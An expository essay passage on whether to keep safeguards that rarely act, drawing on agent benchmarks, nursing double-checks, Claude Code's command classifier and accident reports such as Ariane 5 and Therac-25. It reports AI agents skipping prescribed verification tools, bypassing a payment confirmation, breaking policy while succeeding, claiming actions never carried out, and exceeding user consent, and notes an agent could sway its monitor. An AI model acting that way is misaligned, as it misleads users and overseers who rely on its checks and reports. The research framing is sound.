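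Removing part of a network can also have little effect because another part takes over. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers identified several attention heads, components that move information between words, that copied the right name, "Mary", into the answer. When they disabled these heads together, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed much less before now copied the name instead.

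A backup head looks almost idle in an ordinary run, so finding it requires intervening on it and the heads it backs up together, as with the two invoice checks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar self-repair in language models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained why backups form.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) disabled individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of one type of sentence. The models typically recovered only part of what each head had contributed, and the amount varied considerably between pieces of text. An engineer who has seen a backup work on one task would therefore still have to test it on others before removing the component it backs up.

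## Measurements of agents and people who skip or repeat checks

In the experiments so far, a researcher, a compiler or a debloating tool removed the check. Agents and people also skip steps that are still in their instructions. Researchers can measure how often this happens by counting tool calls in an agent's log or watching nurses on a ward, but the result depends on what they accept as a completed step.

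### The whole procedure, or one step at a time

Schabert and Peters measured skipping on SOP-Bench, whose public version contains 2,163 tasks in 14 domains. Each domain has its own procedure, written by human experts, for work such as classifying dangerous goods or detecting referral fraud, and every task has a known right answer. Schabert and Peters left out the faulty warehouse procedure and ran 15,475 trials on the other 13. They used four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: the small Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5.

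Each model worked under two conditions. In the first, it received the whole procedure in its prompt and decided for itself what to do next. In the second, a server released the steps one at a time, each only after the model reported that it had completed the previous one. The procedure was the same in both conditions.

A run counted as adherent if the model called at least half of the tools expected for the task. A correct answer from a run that fell short of this counted as ungrounded. The results exclude one of the 13 procedures, video annotation, because it branches too widely for a fixed threshold.

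| Model | Adherent runs, whole procedure | Adherent runs, stepwise | Ungrounded answers, whole procedure | Ungrounded answers, stepwise | Change in accuracy with stepwise delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 4.5% | 0.3% | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 3.1% | 0.2% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 2.1% | 0.2% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 2.3% | 0.2% | −3.8 points |

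Shortcuts were common on one procedure, although the averages do not show this. The procedure was business verification, which resembles the checks a bank makes on a new corporate customer. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the four models gave 259 correct answers in 360 trials, and 112 of these were ungrounded. The ungrounded share of correct answers ranged from 31 per cent for GLM to 49 per cent for DeepSeek. When the models received the procedure one step at a time, only 3 of 178 correct answers were ungrounded.

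Ungrounded answers are correct by definition, so counting them leaves out the runs that skipped the tools and got the answer wrong, which were more common. The published rates imply that when a model had the whole procedure and called fewer than half the tools, it was right 19 to 42 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adherent runs were right 80 to 92 per cent of the time. Skipping the tools may not explain the whole gap, because the models tended to abandon hard cases or take shortcuts on them.

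### How a model can be right without the tools

Schabert and Peters describe how DeepSeek reached ungrounded answers in the excluded warehouse procedure. The agent was supposed to call a tool to check whether a package's barcode matched, but the task data already included a column with the result, and DeepSeek read it there. Schabert and Peters do not trace how the models reached their ungrounded answers in business verification, but the invoice agent could take the same shortcut if an invoice arrived with a field saying "bank details match: yes".

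A more precise procedure can also make it easier for a model to skip its tools. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, Schabert and Peters compared an ordinary prose procedure with a version that spelt out tool names, decision thresholds and exceptions. Accuracy rose from 61 to 83 per cent, but the share of correct answers that were ungrounded also rose, from 0.3 to 5.1 per cent. They conclude that the precise version let the model infer answers without calling the tools. If a procedure gives the exact threshold and the task data give the number to check against it, a model can compare the two itself.

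That works as long as the task data are right. If a supplier's record has changed since somebody filled in the "match" field, the agent will repeat the old answer and miss the change that the skipped query would have found.

### A measure that can miss a dropped check

The introduction to *One Step at a Time* describes the business-verification answers as produced without calling any of the prescribed verification tools. The paper's measure is looser, since it also counts runs that called some of the tools but fewer than half. The difference seems modest in practice, because across the twelve procedures, at least three-quarters of each model's ungrounded answers came from runs that called fewer than 30% of the expected tools.

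The threshold matters more for the runs it accepts. Suppose the invoice agent has four tools, which read the invoice, find the order, make the first check and make the second check. An agent that drops the second check still calls three of the four tools and counts as adherent. An agent that drops both checks also counts as adherent, because it still calls half the tools.

The measure compares sets of tool names, so two calls to the same tool count once. If both checks use the same database tool, no threshold lets the measure detect that the agent skipped the second. The measure also doesn't account for the order of the calls, the values the agent sends, or whether the agent uses the reply.

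For two branching procedures, Schabert and Peters had to estimate which tools to expect a run to use. They listed the tools that most of the correct runs had used on the same task when the model had the whole procedure. If most of those runs skipped a check, the list omits that check, and later runs can skip it without penalty.

When Schabert and Peters count a run as adherent only if the model called every expected tool, the advantage of stepwise delivery reverses for two models. With stepwise delivery, adherence falls from 87 to 84 per cent for GLM and from 89 to 83 per cent for Kimi. Under the looser rule, which requires at least half of the expected tools, about 99 per cent of these models' stepwise runs were adherent. So in about 15 per cent of the stepwise runs, the model called at least half of the expected tools but not all. Some of those runs may have ended early for a legitimate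 reason, and in others the model may have skipped a check.

The benchmark can't show which, because it doesn't list the tools each task requires. Schabert and Peters tried to reconstruct the lists. Stepwise delivery looked worse when they used correct runs with the whole procedure as the reference, and the prompt looked worse by a similar amount when they used correct stepwise runs. A neutral reference was available for only two of the twelve procedures. They conclude that the fall in ungrounded answers is robust for Ministral but depends on the measure for the other three models. They acknowledge that the fall is partly built in, since the server withholds the next step until the model reports the current one complete.

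### What faithful execution costs

Stepwise delivery lowered the accuracy of all three capable models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. If only correct answers from adherent runs count, Ministral gained 6.5 points, GLM lost 2.9, and the changes for DeepSeek and Kimi were within the margin of error. About two-thirds of Ministral's gain came from answers that were already correct but ungrounded. Each trial also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took longer by a similar factor.

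Showing a model only the current step caused the largest losses on procedures with many branches, where the model couldn't look ahead. On video classification, the share of runs that followed the procedure and reached the correct answer fell by an average of 21.6 points. That share rose by 39.8 points on detecting falsified web traffic, where models given the whole procedure had often ignored it.

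The trade-off is clearest in business verification. Correct answers fell from 259 to 178, while correct answers from adherent runs rose from 147 to 175. So most of the correct answers lost from shortcuts were not replaced by correct answers from the prescribed route. One possible reason is that the task data agreed with the benchmark's answers more often than the tools did, as in the warehouse. Another is that the models misused the tools or misread their replies.

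A company that only wants the benchmark's answers would prefer the shortcuts, but a bank can't use them if it must show that it verified a customer. The bank has to find out why following the prescribed steps gives the wrong answer half the time.

### A missing confirmation before payment

A finer measure can detect one missing step. In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) tested a payment system in which several agents hand a request to one another. The system is supposed to ask the user for explicit confirmation before it processes a payment. They ran 18 language models on 1,000 requests, 250 of them for payments, five times each, for a total of 90,000 runs. They then compared the handovers in each run, pair by pair, with the expected sequence. Because this comparison counts repeated handovers separately, one missing step lowers the score.

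Ten of the 18 models sometimes skipped the confirmation when the user's request was direct, such as "Process my payment". Four of the ten, including GPT-4.1, completed every payment correctly, so their success rates did not reflect the skipped confirmations.

Huang and colleagues call the skipping systematic. This fairly describes its form, since every hidden deviation followed the same shortcut, but not always its frequency. A run without the confirmation has 8 of the 10 expected handovers and scores 88.9 per cent. GPT-4.1 averaged 99.96 per cent over 1,250 payment runs, so it must have skipped the confirmation in only four or five of them. Qwen2.5-32B skipped it once. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, completed just over half of its payments, and its scores imply that it skipped the confirmation in at least nine in ten of those.

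The measure shows how often a model skipped the confirmation, but not what the confirmation would have prevented. The confirmation protects users who would see the total and decline to pay. The test apparently included no such users, because the expected workflow for every payment request ended in a payment. One can also argue that a person who has just typed "Process my payment" has already confirmed it. Whether that is right depends on how often people misread an amount or forget what is in the basket, which a record of handovers doesn't show.

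### Right outcomes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, score an agent's procedure as well as its outcome. They call a result a corrupt success if the agent reaches the right final state but violates a requirement on the way. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or an online shop under a written policy. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task four times.

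GPT-5 also judged each transcript on whether the agent had obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data correctly, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Under the stricter score, a success counts only if the agent met all six criteria.

| Model | Shop: success | Shop: success with all six conditions | Airline: success | Airline: success with all six conditions |
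|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes were therefore corrupt. The stricter score also changed the ranking. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the shop tasks when only outcomes counted, but lower when procedure counted too. GPT-5 completed 58 per cent of the shop tasks on all four attempts, but only 24 per cent when every attempt also had to meet the six conditions.

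Actions against policy made up 24 to 35 per cent of the violations in the airline tasks, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount, so the violation rates do not measure how often the models skipped checks. GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry out an action after a customer confirmed it but never made the tool call, which is closer to a skipped step. An auditor who relied on the conversation would believe that the action had taken place.

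Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats every violation as equally serious, so an agent fails for misquoting a fare rule just as it does for changing a booking it had no right to change. Under Schabert and Peters's measure, by contrast, an agent can omit any single check and still pass. An evaluator who cares about one particular check would do better to count it separately.

The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on 94 to 95 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the violations the judge reported were real. It is weaker evidence about violations the judge missed, which is a concern because GPT-5 judged its own transcripts and got the best result.

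### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. A double-check is independent if the second nurse checks the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. It is primed if the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses:

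| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete double-check, or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses completed over 93 per cent of the required double-checks. But in nearly all of these cases the second nurse had heard something from the first, so both checks could fail for the same reason.

Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower when it was done than when it was skipped. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well those work. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

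Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which double-checking was optional, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for the double-checked doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make. But careful nurses may also choose to make more checks, in which case the checks themselves would explain less of the difference.

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three of them as good. Nurses carried out the required double-check for 52 to 97 per cent of doses in the studies of adults. In a British children's hospital, nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time. A second, independent answer is arguably most useful for that calculation.

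The evidence on errors was mixed. In a good-quality Finnish study, the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double-check. A trial with 129,234 doses found 2.1 errors per 1,000 with two nurses and 3.0 with one. However, errors fell in all its wards as the trial went on, and it relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error. No study had measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, and that they couldn't tell whether double-checking has little effect or nurses seldom do it properly. They added that a double-check may be most valuable against rare, catastrophic errors, which such studies are poorly suited to detect.

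The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. The reply has a point, because a study in which almost every check is primed is weak evidence for or against independent checks. Still, the current practice takes up a lot of hospital nurses' time.

An observer on a ward can see that a nurse skipped a check, but usually not what the check would have caught. In one simulated trial in the review, researchers planted the errors, so they knew what there was to catch. Under a single-check rule, 9 per cent of nurses noticed a wrong dose and 54 per cent a wrong drug. Under a double-check rule, 33 per cent noticed the wrong dose and 100 per cent the wrong drug. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the trial had only 43 pairs of nurses and the two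 groups handled different drugs. Independent double-checks found both errors more often than primed ones did.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons nurses skip checks: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. In one study it cites, nurses deliberately skipped the check when they were confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. This resembles the reasoning of a developer who drops a check because it never finds a problem, and it has the same weakness, since a nurse who has misread a label may feel just as confident as one who has read it correctly.

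### Approving an agent's commands

Developers who supervise coding agents also make the same check many times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. A later post from the company, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97 per cent.

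A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

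In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the requests with an automated check as the default on several of its plans. A language model classifies commands before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 per cent.

In the same study, the human check would have added little as a backup to the classifier. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. However, people who saw only a few requests a day might read them more carefully than the testers did.

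Anthropic made the classifier partly independent of the agent by giving it the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Otherwise the agent might persuade it to approve a bad command, much as a nurse who reads out a dose can influence the second nurse checking it. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

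These are a company's figures about its own product, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than the mistakes agents usually make. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped. In most of the missed cases, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

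## Accident reports in which a safeguard had been judged unnecessary

Accident investigators start from a case in which a check was needed, which someone counting skipped checks on a ward or in an agent's log seldom sees. They can often work out which safeguard was missing, why people had left it out, and what it would probably have done. Like the invoice developers, the engineers in these reports usually left out a safeguard because it used resources and they did not expect to need it.

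### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran on standby while the other was active.

Both units ran an alignment program, which works out the direction of gravity and of north before launch. The program converted several numbers from one format to another, and a conversion would fail if the number was too large. Engineers found seven variables that could cause this failure. They protected only four, because they wanted to use at most 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that the other three either had physical limits or were well within the safe range.

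One of the three, called the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. On an Ariane 4 flight it could not reach the limit while the program was running. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value passed the limit about 37 seconds into the sequence. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then interpreted the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

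Leaving out the protection had therefore made no difference on Ariane 4. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to examine the unprotected variables. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The source code did not explain why three variables lacked protection, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to question the decision.

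The project had also dropped a test that could have revealed the problem. In 1992 it decided to simulate the whole flight with software substitutes for the two units instead of the real ones. The board accepted the technical reasons but saw a risk in assuming that earlier tests, or service on Ariane 4, had already validated the units. The earlier tests had not included Ariane 5's trajectory.

The accident also supports removing unnecessary functions, since switching off the alignment program at lift-off would have saved the rocket. The program served no purpose on Ariane 5 after that point. On Ariane 4, it kept running for the first part of the flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. This had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the feature, presumably because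 they didn't want to change software that worked. The board's first recommendation was to switch the function off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that isn't needed.

The units shut down after the error because of a safeguard meant for random hardware faults. Their specification required a unit to shut down after any error, on the assumption that the other unit was healthy. Because both units ran the same software, this switched off two working devices, an extreme case of the common-cause failure calculated earlier. A rocket in flight also can't stop and wait for a person, as an invoice agent can. The board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

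### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, which kept the hardware interlocks of older machines. These interlocks physically prevent the beam from turning on in an unsafe state. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion,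 without justifying the figure.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, because the equipment in its path absorbed much of the energy. A patient could receive an enormous dose if the strong beam came on when the turntable was not in the X-ray position. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation).

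| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Harm to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip injury; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Tissue damage, scarring and minor disability |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of complications five months later |
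| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 when AECL reproduced the fault | Brain injury; died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

In both Tyler accidents, the operator had typed "x" for X-rays and then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction in that time, one part of the program kept the X-ray settings while another moved the turntable to the electron position. Apparently no check compared the settings with the turntable's position. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist explained that the typing had to be fast. Experienced operators typed quickly, so a slower test would have missed a fault that occurred in ordinary use.

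The software checked the turntable's position, but sometimes skipped the check. The program ran it only if a counter was not zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The routine ran several hundred times during a set-up, and the skipped checks usually had no consequences. In the 1987 accident, the operator gave the "set" command at the moment the counter reached zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

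The Therac-20 had the same software fault that caused the Tyler accidents. At a teaching centre in Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week when new students began using it, then stopped tripping for months. After hearing about Tyler, the physicist Frank Borger found that certain ways of editing the treatment data caused the trips. The hardware had been preventing the beam from turning on, but people had treated the trips as a nuisance. Leveson and Turner don't say whether AECL could have known about such trips when it designed the Therac-25.

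This comparison is unusually good evidence for a safeguard, because much the same fault blew fuses when the hardware protection was present and led to the deaths of two patients when it was absent. But Leveson and Turner warn against naming a single cause. The software was poorly designed throughout, and AECL was slow to believe reports of overdoses.

AECL also had chances to add protection after the first accidents. It blamed the Hamilton overdose on a faulty position switch, although it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Hospital staff in Yakima later cited this claim to explain why they had not suspected the machine when a patient developed burns. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November 1985, but AECL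 did not install it then. At a users' meeting in 1986, AECL called an interlock that a Vancouver clinic had added to its machine "redundant", but the users disagreed. AECL announced an independent turntable monitor and a hardware interlock for all the machines only after the last accident.

Operators can learn to ignore a safeguard that triggers too often. One therapist who used the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators had learned to press a key and carry on. In the first Tyler accident, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The operator pressed the key, and the machine irradiated the patient again as he was trying to get up.

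In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson notes that manufacturers still use hardware backups, but software often controls them. A fault in that software could also disable the backup.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

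Volvo had equipped the car with a system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

Uber's software also limited its own emergency braking. After detecting an emergency, it waited one second before braking, to avoid reacting violently to false alarms. It then braked as hard as its settings allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, leaving any further action to the human operator. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018), emergency braking was not enabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for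 erratic vehicle behavior".

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording simpler with a tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. The operator in the crash was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before impact. A second person in the front might have noticed the pedestrian, or that the operator was looking at her phone, though the company could argue that it had removed only a note-taker.

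The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her, as the probable cause. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.
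- The pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

This statement does not mention the decisions to disable Volvo's system or remove the second operator. In separate findings, the board concluded that both decisions reduced redundancy and that deactivating Volvo's system increased the risk of testing on public roads. It is therefore fair to say that the NTSB considered these decisions dangerous, but not that it named either as the cause of the crash. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that repeating the same uneventful route inevitably makes a driver less vigilant, so he finds it inexplicable that the board named the operator as the cause and Uber as merely a contributor.

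Volvo's simulations provide some evidence of what its system would have done. Across 20 variations of the pedestrian's path and speed, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was supposed to avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

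After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands. It kept Volvo's system on and put a second person back in the car. The original incompatibility was a good reason not to run the two systems together unchanged, but it didn't justify testing on public roads without an adequate substitute for Volvo's system.

Uber's clean record on this route would not have established that one person per car was enough. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its records from September 2016 onwards show no earlier collision with a pedestrian. Even if all those trips were comparable, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would be six such collisions per 100,000 trips. Many of the trips presumably took place when the cars still carried two people, so they are weak evidence about cars carrying one.

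### A fault hidden for four years

Redundancy can be dangerous when it hides the failure of one part. Johnson and Holloway describe such a case on a Boeing 777 in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, drawing on the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation.

In June 2001, one of the aircraft's accelerometers, which measure changes in its motion, failed and began giving falsely high readings. The unit that combined the readings excluded that accelerometer and used the others, so the aircraft kept flying normally. The fault produced a message for maintenance staff, but the pilots did not see it. The manufacturer told airlines that replacing the unit because of this message alone was an economic decision, not a safety one.

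A second accelerometer failed on 1 August 2005, as the aircraft climbed away from Perth on a flight to Malaysia. Because of a software error, the unit no longer treated the first accelerometer as faulty after a restart, so it used its false readings again. The pilots received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. The nose pitched up, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots regained control and returned to Perth.

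Redundancy had hidden the software error too, because additional checks elsewhere in early versions of the program made it harmless. A later version, written partly to make workshop repairs easier, exposed it. Someone testing only the early versions could have mistakenly concluded that the code for handling failed accelerometers was correct.

Designers had expected the 777's backups to take over without help from the crew. Earlier aircraft types had a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the 777's handbook referred pilots to similar information only after a particular warning. That warning did not appear on this flight, so the pilots had little help in deciding which instruments to trust.

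But the case is also evidence for keeping a safeguard that seems useless. When the aircraft's inputs differed implausibly, another part of the software passed on a middle value. The designers had considered this feature unnecessary during analysis and testing, but it made the upset less severe. Johnson and Holloway want crews and maintenance staff to be able to see when part of a redundant system has already failed, and they don't recommend less redundancy.

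The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose the first check on bank details stops working in March, and the second catches every error the first should have caught. Payments remain correct, so the company still believes it has two working checks. The only sign of the failure is in the second check's log, which now records errors that the first check used to catch. If a developer then removes the second check, relying on tests from before March, the company has no working check on bank details.

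### Checks dropped without an accident

These cases show how leaving out a safeguard can lead to disaster, but not how often it does. Investigators study accidents and near misses, so if a company drops a check and nothing happens, there is usually no report. Suppose 10,000 companies each drop a check and ten of them have an accident as a result. The risk is one in 1,000. If only 20 companies had dropped a check and ten had an accident as a result, the risk would be one in two. In both cases, someone who read the ten reports would find a dropped check in every one.

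The reports also include cases in which a missing safeguard caused no serious harm. The Ariane engineers left three variables unprotected, and only one of them, the horizontal bias, caused the failure. The clinic in Tyler treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident with the machine. These figures are consistent with safeguards that were rarely needed and critical when they were, but they don't show how many similar omissions elsewhere never mattered.

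Accident reports also leave out most cases in which a safeguard worked. Borger connected the blown fuses in Chicago with a software fault only because patients had died on another machine. If the Therac-25 had kept the same hardware protection, the fault might have remained a minor annoyance on both machines, and nobody would have counted the overdoses it prevented. A collection of accident reports can therefore lead readers to overestimate the danger of dropping checks in general and underestimate how often the remaining checks work.

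Hindsight makes the missing safeguard look more obvious than it was. The engineers had to choose among many possible precautions without knowing which one would matter. In judging them, it helps to ask whether a practical test would have exposed the problem. A test could have exposed the Ariane problem, since simulations after the accident reproduced the failure from the actual trajectory. The Boeing case is harder to judge, because a test would have needed one accelerometer to fail with a high reading, then a restart, then a similar failure in a second accelerometer while the first was still giving false readings. Johnson and Holloway think risk-based testing was unlikely to include this sequence.

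The accidents that investigators study may not be typical. Leveson and Turner say that coding errors such as those in the Therac-25 are unusual among computer-related accidents, which more often involve missing or mistaken requirements. The Ariane 5 accident, where the specification omitted the new trajectory, is closer to the usual pattern.

The record of the Therac-25 is also incomplete. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so little information is available about how AECL developed and managed the software. At the time, US hospitals did not have to report such incidents to the manufacturer or to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Leveson and Turner cite a government study which found that the agency learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

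## Engineering practice for a safeguard that never acts

Software developers and safety regulators have to decide whether to keep a safeguard before anyone has needed it, whereas accident investigators judge a missing one afterward. Some developers and regulators have written rules for safeguards that never act in testing. The rules differ mainly in what counts as a good enough reason to remove one.

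### SQLite's three versions of a check

SQLite is a widely used database engine that developers build into other programs. Its core has about 156,000 lines of code, and its developers maintain 590 times as much test code. Their tests cover every branch in the core, so wherever the program can go one of two ways, some test makes it go each way. If a check never fires, no test can reach the code that handles a failure, so the developers would seem to have to accept incomplete coverage or delete the check.

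They avoid both by marking the condition. They wrap a condition that they expect always to be true in ALWAYS(), and one that they expect never to be true in NEVER(). Both are macros, labels that are swapped for other code when the program is compiled. The developers build SQLite in three versions, with a different replacement in each:

| Version | Treatment of ALWAYS(X) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | Stop the program if X is false | Alert the developers to a wrong assumption |
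| Coverage measurement | Replace X with "true" | Remove the branch that no test can reach |
| Release | Evaluate X and act on the result | Protect users if the assumption is wrong |

Every test must give the same result in all three versions. The developers also test that the macros are in their release form. Without this test, they could ship the coverage version by mistake, and the other tests would not detect its missing checks.

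In a separate note on assertions, SQLite's developers say they use assert() when they have a proof that a condition always holds. It stops the program in ordinary testing if the condition is false, but does nothing in the release. They use ALWAYS() or NEVER() if they have no proof, or if the proof is complicated or relies on code that may change. A version from 2018 had 5,290 assertions and only 151 uses of ALWAYS() and NEVER(). Leaving the assertions on would make SQLite about three times slower, so the developers drop these checks from the release, but only where they believe they have a proof.

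One use of ALWAYS() protects a search through a linked list. The item should be on the list, but a bug elsewhere might have damaged the list, and the search would then run off the end. The developers describe such checks as defence in depth. Because no test reaches the code that follows a failed check, they recommend keeping that code very simple, such as a return statement, so that a person can verify it by reading.

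Even simple code can be wrong. Miklankova (2024), in *Do ALWAYS() checks in btree.c test correct condition?*, described a loop through an array of six elements, numbered 0 to 5. An ALWAYS() check ends the loop if the counter reaches 6, but the next line uses the counter to read from an array, so it would read past the end. Richard Hipp, SQLite's creator, replied that the counter never reaches 6, and he added assertions after the loop. But the check is there in case the counter does reach 6, and the new assertions do nothing in the release. Miklankova seems right that the check would not prevent the error it guards against.

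### Full coverage and defensive code

According to SQLite's developers, code with full coverage tends to do worse against fuzzers. Full coverage discourages defensive branches that no test can reach, and without those branches a fuzzer is more likely to find an input that causes trouble. The developers concentrated on coverage for much of the project's history. After a much better fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, appeared in 2014, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite for a while. The developers still maintain full coverage, but they now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing. They say the two methods help each other, since thorough tests let them fix what a fuzzer finds with little risk of introducing new errors.

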